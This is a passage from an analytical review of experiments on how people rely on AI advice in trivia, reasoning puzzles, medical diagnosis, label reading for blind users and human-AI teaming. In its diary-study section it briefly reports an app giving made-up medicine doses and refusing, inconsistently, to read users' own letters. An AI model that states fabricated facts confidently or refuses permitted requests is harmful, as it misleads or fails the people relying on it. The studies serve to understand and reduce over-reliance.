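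Their average confidence also rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in experiment 2, the only one that measured it. This reaction to advice is unusual, since research on human advisers, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, finds that people typically move only about a third of the way towards someone else's opinion. Capraro told IBM Think that the behaviour looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether".

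Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 3, these stakes reduced the average number of times people consulted the model from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. Right answers rose from 11% to 16%, and "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8%. People who faced the same stakes without the model said "I don't know" 41% of the time.

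With these payments, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants would have lost nothing by declining every question, but judging by the published averages, they lost about six cents per question with the model and about one cent without it.

These findings don't show how often AI advice does harm in ordinary use. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they frequently answered most of the questions correctly, though all three models failed on the hardest. It is also unknown whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. Answering would often be sensible in that case.

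Wrong advice can affect medical diagnosis as well as answers to film trivia. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. When the explanations were misleading, the students' confidence was not a reliable sign of whether their answers were right.

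### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that people can work out by thinking, which was hard to do with the film questions. Their experiments are based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

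Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task, such as the arithmetic, and keeps reasoning about the rest. They see automation bias as narrower because it refers to particular errors people make with automated tools, whereas surrender is a general tendency to stop thinking once an answer is available.

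Participants worked on seven puzzles, and most could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, each with a short justification. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

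| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates how often people surrendered. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without an assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "followed" wrong advice may have reached the same answer themselves before seeing that the assistant agreed. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. It includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so the effect was probably larger on the puzzles where they did.

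Yet the assistant helped overall: averaged over right and wrong advice, participants who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than those without it. An assistant that is wrong half the time can still raise accuracy if its users would be wrong more often on their own. Shaw and Nave emphasise the drop in accuracy when the assistant erred, but also say that surrender is not inherently irrational.

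In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it changed how well they told good advice from bad. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. This resembles display B, in that people became more selective and not just more or less accepting. Because the group received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

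Even these participants followed more than half of the wrong answers. The assistant was wrong half the time, and on average it did not help them when they worked carefully. They solved 63.3% of the puzzles with it available, about the same as their 64.2% success rate on the one puzzle each had to do alone.

Access to the assistant also raised confidence, from 65% to 77% in the first experiment. In the third experiment, participants were already overconfident on the puzzle they did alone, with an average confidence of 77.5% and an accuracy of about 53%. With the assistant, confidence was 82.2% and accuracy about 56%, so the gap hardly widened, which suggests that the overconfidence did not come only from the assistant. More worryingly, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong, so their own doubts gave them little warning of its errors.

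In the first experiment, participants who reported more trust in AI consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Trust also predicted following the assistant in the second experiment, under different time limits. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted wrong answers more in the first experiment, but scores did not predict who followed the assistant in the second.

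### Signs of over-reliance during a conversation

Researchers usually detect over-reliance by comparing a person's final answer with the correct one. This comes too late to help the person, and it is impossible when nobody knows the correct answer. Liu and colleagues instead looked for signs of over-reliance in how people behave while they work.

The researchers recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks: ranking items by their importance for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip. Participants worked with a chat system based on GPT-4, in which the researchers had planted plausible false information. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers measured over-reliance by how much of the false information ended up in a participant's final answers.

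People who kept the errors out tended to read the task carefully before starting. They worked more independently once they had verified the model's response, and often edited the text they had pasted. People who let the errors in tended to skip the initial reading, return repeatedly to the model's responses and copy whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked the model a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information. Asking the same model again is a weak check because the second answer may repeat the mistake behind the first.

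These are correlations, and the study encouraged some copying by telling participants to use the model and setting time limits that made its help necessary. Someone may also paste a paragraph unchanged after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues hope that such signs will eventually allow software to step in only when a user seems to be relying too much on the model. Such software would also interrupt people who had good reason to accept the answer, unless it could distinguish them from people who had not checked it.

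Copying a model's suggestions is not in itself over-reliance. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, some of the time with AI suggestions. Participants who saw a complete suggestion wrote text that was more similar to it. But the researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so reusing them added no factual errors. The overlap measures the model's influence on the writing, and that influence may be a concern for other reasons, such as its effect on what a student learns from the exercise.

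### When accepting without checking makes sense

Checking takes time and effort, so someone who occasionally accepts a wrong answer may still be better off than someone who checks everything. Welzel and Vincent summarise research by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explains over-reliance as a trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit. In this account, people rely less on an AI system when verifying its answer is easier than doing the task themselves.

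The quantities in the accuracy formula show when checking is worthwhile. The model is right with probability *a*. Here the person makes the final decision, so let *d* be the probability that a check leads them to override a wrong answer, and *f* the probability that it leads them to override a right one. If there are two possible answers, an error costs *L* and a check costs *c*, then checking pays when

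((1 − *a*)*d* − *af*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a one-minute check catches 60% of its errors and never leads the person to reject a right answer. Checking 100 answers then takes 100 minutes and prevents three errors, so it saves time only if an error would waste more than about 33 minutes.

For the used-car participants, the expression in brackets is 0.25 × 0.39 − 0.75 × 0.28, or about −0.11. They got about 11 more decisions in 100 wrong than they would have by accepting every verdict. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, their way of checking would have left them worse off even if it had taken no effort.

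This objection also weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' claim that participants in the film experiments can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions on which the model fails. Someone whose assistant is normally right could reasonably expect it to know the colour of a football kit. The experiments show how harmful it is to accept the model's answers when they are wrong, but not whether people were unreasonable to accept them.

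People became more careful when money was at stake, which also fits the cost-benefit account. In the other conditions, part of what looks like blind faith may be an unwillingness to work hard without a reward.

But this defence requires users to know how accurate the model is on the kind of question at hand, which is hard to judge from general experience. For example, someone who learned from the first descriptions to trust the app in the diary study would check its readings of labels too little, because it was wrong far more often about text. Not knowing the model's accuracy can lead to mistakes in both directions, which may partly explain why people accepted too little advice about cars and too much about films.

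A wish to save effort also doesn't easily explain the confidence results. Someone who deliberately skips a check should still be only as confident as the model's record warrants. In the third puzzle experiment, the assistant was wrong half the time, but telling people after each puzzle whether they had been right did not reliably lower their confidence.

Accepting every answer may suit a busy employee when the errors harm a customer or a patient instead. It also removes the protection that the employer was counting on. If the person never overrides the model, *d* and *f* are both zero and the pair is exactly as accurate as the model, so a hospital that lists a doctor's review as a safeguard would be counting the model's judgment twice.

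## Whether the person can check the answer

People can override a model at the right moments only if they can check its output against evidence from another source. Rereading a fluent answer or asking the same model whether it is sure doesn't verify the answer, because all the information still comes from the model.

In the accuracy formula, verification makes *d*, the chance of objecting to a wrong answer, larger than *f*, the chance of objecting to a right one. Someone with no evidence objects to both equally often, so their objections don't help identify wrong answers. The used-car participants overrode wrong verdicts only somewhat more often than right ones.

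A user may be able to check a model's answer at a glance, as when the model gets the colour of a mug wrong and the user is looking at it. Checking may take skill, as with hearing a murmur in a recording of a heartbeat. Or the user may have no access to the evidence, as when someone who is blind needs to know what is printed on a medicine box. The person matters as much as the task, since a dermatologist can see things in a photograph of a mole that most people can't. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs (BMJ, 2026), which assumes that clinicians can tell when an output is wrong.

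### Evidence in plain view

Evidence that is easy to check only helps people who look at it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system helped most participants, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. The display listed the ingredients the system had recognised, so participants could have noticed the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph.

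On those meals, people without the system picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away did so 8% of the time, about as often as someone choosing from the list at random. Most of them (64%) took the ingredient the system had suggested. They presumably could have done as well as the unaided group, but they relied on the suggestion instead of judging the plate for themselves. The explanation may have made this worse by drawing attention away from the error, since its figures for carbohydrate and flavour described the proposed replacements.

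People sometimes see the evidence they need to check an answer only one case at a time. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which doctors treated patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had wrongly sorted the patients into those with high and low sensitivity to the treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective for the "high" group. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors made the same mistake.

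The doctors could see whether each patient recovered, but they could detect the system's error only by comparing recovery rates across many patients, which is hard to do from memory. The doctors did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. Medical training teaches people to read symptoms, which doesn't help much with keeping count of recoveries.

### Listening for a murmur

Heart valves make a "lub-dub" sound as they close. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) explains that clinicians listen to this sound and any abnormal ones through a stethoscope, and make an initial diagnosis by ear alone. All the evidence is in the sound, but a listener needs practice to recognise a murmur, the noise of blood flowing abnormally.

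*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) used this task to test whether physicians notice when an AI system stops working. The study had 48 participants. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each person classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal and could replay them as often as they liked.

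The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but they had set its recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to answer first and could then revise their answer.

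Accuracy with the system fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that judged unaided, first answers showed no significant decline, which suggests that the later recordings weren't harder and that the listeners hadn't become worse at listening. The wrong recommendations led listeners to make mistakes on recordings they could have judged correctly. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so listeners must have rejected some of them to reach 58%.

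Only six of the 48 people mentioned the declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 mentioned it when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

It was reasonable to defer to the system at first. Take a listener who is right 80% of the time without help (an invented figure) and believes the claim of 96%. If their errors are independent of the system's, then when the two disagree, the probability that the system is right is

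0.96 × 0.20 / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

By the last block, however, this listener would agree with the system on only two of ten recordings, down from about seven of the first ten. Poor listening could not easily explain the drop, because even someone guessing between the two options would agree with the system about half the time. Frequent disagreement over ten recordings was therefore much better evidence of a malfunction than any single disagreement, but a listener had to keep count to notice it.

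Participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers over the four blocks, although the answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues report that this confidence declined sooner than trust in the system, and tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgment. They also think hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor with one patient, because they can monitor many cases at once.

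The experiment can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong recommendations in the last block. Every participant also went through the blocks in the same order. Real malfunctions may be less extreme, which would leave doctors with more correct advice but make the problem harder to notice.

### Skin diagnosis with and without training

Older research gives mixed support to the idea that expertise protects people from wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48% of cases. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians reading electrocardiograms did far worse with wrong advice than with none.

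*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with different amounts of training. The 623 lay participants first received a tutorial on warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders, then judged whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Each person saw 12 images, and the AI system classified ten of them correctly.

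The system gave everyone its verdict and its confidence. Some participants also saw a heat map of the image regions that had mattered most, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an older multimodal model. The table shows how many percentage points each display added to or took from lay participants' accuracy:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
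|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped more when the system was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Final accuracy was highest with the written explanation because the system was right five times out of six, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the bare verdict would become the better display once the system's accuracy dropped below about 58%.

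Across all displays, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Harmless moles and melanomas were about equally common in the images, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. The advice mainly reduced false alarms, which is less valuable for a potentially fatal disease than catching cancers that people would otherwise miss.

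The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph, with up to three diagnoses allowed. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the system's advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the system's errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians form their own diagnosis and use what they have learned to test the AI's output, so they notice when it is wrong.

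Part of this result has a simpler explanation, which is that wrong advice can't lower accuracy on a case the physician would have gotten wrong anyway. Each physician received wrong advice on two or three cases, and at 11.5% accuracy would have had only about 0.3 right answers to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis would look resilient, because accuracy on that case would stay at zero.

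The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. With the system's help, their first choice was right in about a third of cases, although the system was right in about four-fifths. Someone who mostly ignores advice will also resist wrong advice, even if they can't tell it from correct advice. The physicians' behavior is partly the under-reliance described earlier.

Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if all of their right answers came on cases where the system was also right. A slightly larger share of students than physicians were deferential, and the difference was statistically significant. But someone who lacks the skill to diagnose either of the cases the system got wrong will also count as deferential, even if they never followed its advice. The definition may therefore partly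 explain why deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice.

It is therefore plausible that training protects people from wrong advice, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines about this study suggest. It is strongest for the lay group, which clearly lost accuracy when the advice was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll in which one in three people reported using AI for health advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how, when such advice is wrong, the doctor may have to make the diagnosis and also talk the patient out of the one they arrived with.

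### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help a person verify an answer if checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task. For example, a model that reads an expiry date from a crowded label can add that the date is printed beside the barcode. A sighted user can then check that spot instead of searching the whole label.

A person can use an explanation to check an answer only if it refers to something they can inspect, and if the inspection would usually turn out differently when the answer is wrong. For example, if a model reads out a date and says it is printed beside the barcode, a sighted user who looks there and finds a different date has caught the error.

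The skin explanations often failed the second condition. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by saying that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay person could see that this was roughly true. But unusual moles can also be asymmetrical, so the check seemed to confirm the diagnosis even though it could not distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations mostly cited real but ambiguous features and rarely included invented ones.

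The way the researchers produced the explanations made this almost inevitable. A separate model made each diagnosis, and the researchers then instructed GPT-4V to give reasons for it. They told it to follow the standard list of warning signs but skip those without visual evidence, so a reader would not learn that most of the signs were absent. GPT-4V would have produced reasons for either diagnosis, so a reader could not tell from the existence of an explanation whether the diagnosis was right.

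A model that makes its own diagnosis might explain it differently, and a prompt that asked for evidence on both sides could produce more useful text. Xu and colleagues tested neither possibility, though they acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the system was right, low-quality written explanations helped lay participants more than low-quality visual ones did, by about 12 points over heat maps and nine over similar images. If participants had been using the explanations to check the system's answer, poor ones should have helped little. Participants seem instead to have treated fluent writing as a sign that the system was reliable.

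The written explanation may have affected physicians differently. It raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the verdict alone, although that difference was not statistically significant. But physicians who read the explanations had a better idea of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI help. This could be valuable even without a gain in accuracy, because a physician who knows which answers are uncertain can order another test or refer the patient.

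Explanations designed for specialists have also produced a modest benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI system's verdicts alone and 82.7% when the system also explained them. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. The lay participants in the skin study also found written explanations convincing, so greater trust and confidence are desirable only if they rise more when the system is right.

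### Making people judge first

If people neglect their own evidence once they have seen an answer, one remedy is to make them use it first. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgments. They tried three versions in the meal experiment: some participants decided before seeing the system's suggestion and could then change their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it.

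The table shows how often participants found the main source of carbohydrate. Buçinca and colleagues published the first two rows, and the third is an estimate based on them, given that the system was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

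Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the system was wrong. But people still followed 48% of its wrong suggestions and did much worse than those with no system. Accuracy over all meals barely improved, apparently because participants also rejected more of the right suggestions. These results suggest that forcing would lower overall accuracy if the system were right more than about 80% of the time and people behaved the same way. It might still be worthwhile if the system's errors were especially serious.

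Participants found the forcing designs more complex to use. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more, but this depends on the measure. Only those people improved significantly on the full task of choosing both ingredients when the system was wrong. Both groups improved at finding the source of carbohydrate, by 21 and 17 points.

The heart-sound experiment seems to show the opposite. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who had judged first finished with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who had seen the recommendation first. The pattern of differences over the four blocks was statistically significant. The gap in the last block is less certain, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% interval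 for that gap of about −2 to +27 points. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first helped, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

In the skin study, the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's, largely because the share of deferential participants was higher when the system's suggestion came first. It was 19 percentage points higher among physicians who read written explanations. Among lay people it was about eight points higher on average, which was not statistically significant. Since this measure partly reflects skill, the accuracy results deserve more weight.

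Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. "Forcing" in the meal experiment covers three designs, and only one required people to make a judgment first. Another made them wait 30 seconds, which gives them time to think without committing them to an answer that the system then contradicts. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, but their published averages combine them, so the effect of judging first on its own is uncertain.

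The evidence also differed in how easy it was to check. A participant who had already noticed the bread on a plate could see that the system had missed it, whatever they were told about the system's accuracy. A faint murmur is easier to doubt, and a person who listens again after a contradictory recommendation may hear what the recommendation led them to expect.

Judging first may even have made doubt more likely. Participants who saw the recommendation first gave one answer per recording. Those who judged first gave an answer, saw a contradictory recommendation from a supposedly 96% accurate system, and had to answer again. In the last block, this happened every time they were right. Changing those correct answers could only lower their accuracy, just as it would for a model whose user disputes its correct answers.

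This last explanation suggests a test that none of the three studies ran. Researchers could have people judge first and then, after every ten cases, show them how often they had disagreed with the system, a running count that the heart-sound participants lacked. Trials of whole diagnostic workflows, which vary more than the order of two opinions, may also give different results.

### When the evidence is out of reach

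A person can judge first only if they have something to judge from. A blind person who photographs a medicine box to learn the dose usually doesn't. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran a diary study of people in this position who regularly used a model-based app. The participants recorded 551 uses and asked follow-up questions in 375 of them. The model gave false information in response to about a fifth of these questions and declined to answer another 10.8%.

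Participants were still fairly happy with the app, rating their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and its trustworthiness at 3.76. They had good reason to be, since its first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. In the researchers' previous study, an app built on older image-captioning software averaged 1.96 for accuracy, and its satisfaction rating was only 2.76.

But ratings can reflect only the errors that people notice. The wrong answers included addresses, cooking times and medicine doses that sounded reasonable. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may take the length, detail and human-like style of a response as signs that they can trust it, and a response with a made-up dose can have all three. Older tools were worse at reading labels. In one study, two such tools read every word on flat printed pages but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces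 such as pill bottles. Their failures may have been easier to spot, though, because output with most of the words wrong probably sounds wrong.

Blind users check answers where they can by using their other senses or asking a sighted person, according to earlier research reviewed by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. When a tool fails, they also reword the question, switch to another way of getting the information or seek help elsewhere. A user can feel that a "bottle" is really a box, but can't distinguish 100 mg from 200 mg on a printed label by touch. Rewording the question may produce a better answer, but it gives the user no independent way to check that answer.

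A sighted person can verify the model's answer, and services such as Be My Eyes and Aira offer this help by live video. Its drawbacks include limited availability and loss of privacy. Checking this way also takes as much effort as doing the task without the model, because a volunteer who can confirm the dose could have read it out in the first place. Someone who had every label checked would therefore gain nothing from the app, but without any checks they would have no protection against its errors.

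Label readings most need checking, because the model made more errors about text and graphics than in its follow-up answers overall, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. But users can't learn from experience which answers to check if they don't notice most errors. The participants were all experienced users of such apps, so beginners may find this even harder.

A model could make the choice easier by declining to answer when it can't read a label, but in the diary study a refusal didn't reliably mean that the text was unreadable. The app sometimes refused to read names and addresses from people's own letters, yet it read other participants their salary details and medical labels showing their full names. A user who gets a refusal therefore can't tell whether to take a better photograph or give up.

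Another approach, used in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), is to show users where several descriptions of the same picture disagree. If three descriptions of a medicine label give three different doses, the user can tell without seeing the box that at least two are wrong, and can call someone. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, because a blurred photograph can cause a model to make the same error every time.

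## When a person and a model together do better than either alone

A hospital can let a doctor decide alone, let an AI system decide alone, or have the doctor decide with the system's advice. If the advice makes the doctor more accurate, but no more accurate than the system alone, the pair has achieved augmentation without complementarity.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. Augmentation can then be enough, because it only matters whether the AI system helps the person. But they add that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams assume complementarity, since otherwise one could simply use the better partner alone.

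### The ceiling

Suppose that a person answers 70% of questions correctly and a model answers 80%. Choosing between their answers can't help when both are wrong, so the best possible result depends on how many errors they share. Per 100 questions:

| | Person shares all the model's errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Only the model right | 10 | 24 | 30 |
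| Only the person right | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Suppose a person gets 30% of questions wrong and a model gets 20% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would score 94%. If the person also misses every question the model misses, the highest possible score is 80%, which the model reaches alone.

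This is why the overlap between a person's errors and the model's matters more than the person's average skill. If the model is right 80% of the time, a person who is right only 60% of the time but whose errors are independent of the model's raises the pair's maximum accuracy to 92%. A person who is right 79% of the time but shares all of the model's errors leaves the maximum at 80%, because she can't correct any of them. Some overlap is likely in practice, since blurred labels and unusual cases are hard for both people and models.

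The pair reaches the ceiling only if it believes the right partner every time they disagree. If the questions have two options, the partners with independent errors disagree on 38 of the 100. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give 75 right answers on average, halfway between the two partners' scores. Always siding with the model would give 80. To beat the model, the pair has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) correctly. The used-car buyers described earlier fell well short of that, since only about a third of the verdicts they overrode were wrong.

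The ceiling applies only when the pair chooses between two existing answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a pair may also settle on an answer that neither partner first proposed.

### How much room there is in practice

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much combining answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online could improve accuracy. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so choosing between their answers could raise accuracy to at most about 78%. Judging by the published accuracies, that 8.9% would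 have been about 12% if the people's and the model's errors had been independent within each of the eight sets of questions.

The researchers achieved almost none of this possible improvement. Their software chose between the person's answer and the model's by comparing how confident each was, after correcting both for over- and underconfidence. This gave 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 points more than the model alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the researchers could not use its confidence to tell which questions to hand to people.

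The researchers then tried helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. Participants who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, improved their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

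Splitting questions into smaller parts and giving people the parts the model was unsure of helped on some tasks but not others. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, though there were only about 30 of these questions. It did not rise on detecting deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest this was because the parts were about what was said in a conversation, not whether one speaker was deceiving the other.

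Experts and AI systems may make different errors when they read medical scans. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists missed 12 cases of bleeding inside the skull and an AI system missed 45, but they missed none of the same cases. Counting every scan that either one flagged as a bleed would have caught every bleed in the sample. It would also have produced many false alarms, because the system wrongly flagged 12.65% of patients without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists, so someone would still have to decide which flags to believe. The title describes the radiologists as AI-assisted, so their readings may not have been independent of the system's.

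*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in the chest X-rays of 920 emergency patients. Combining the findings of one physician and one AI system caught more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms.

### What 106 experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together performed. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

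| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

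On average, then, the experiments found augmentation without complementarity. In decision tasks, such as spotting deepfakes or diagnosing a patient, participants chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, says that pairs were often better than either partner at many creative tasks. But the pooled estimate for those tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and isn't significantly different from zero. The evidence that pairs did better at creation tasks than at decision tasks is stronger than the evidence that they beat both partners at creation tasks.

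Which partner was stronger mattered most. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same experimental design for several tasks:

| | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. The bird result fits this. Participants did better than the 81% they would have scored by always keeping their own answers, so they must have accepted advice selectively. With the reviews, people were barely better than guessing. If their errors were independent of the system's, the system would have been right in 69% of disagreements, and a person who often insisted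 on their own view would have made the final decisions less accurate.

Comparing a pair with its better partner makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because the higher of the two partners' scores in an experiment is probably inflated by luck. This bias is largest when the partners are nearly equal, and it is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

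The experiments are old for this field, and most of them tested AI systems that classify or predict rather than generate text. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI only and an almost entirely new set of studies. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

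The comparison with the better partner uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few researchers had measured how the AI system performed alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the meta-analysts checked only about 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two meta-analyses that share little material reached the same conclusion.

Nearly all the early experiments gave both partners the whole question. Only three divided the work in advance, too few to show whether that helps (*g* = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the work in some way did better, whether compared with the person alone or with the better partner. Researchers probably divide tasks that are easy to divide, so this association doesn't prove that dividing other tasks would help.

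### Whether people had a chance to learn

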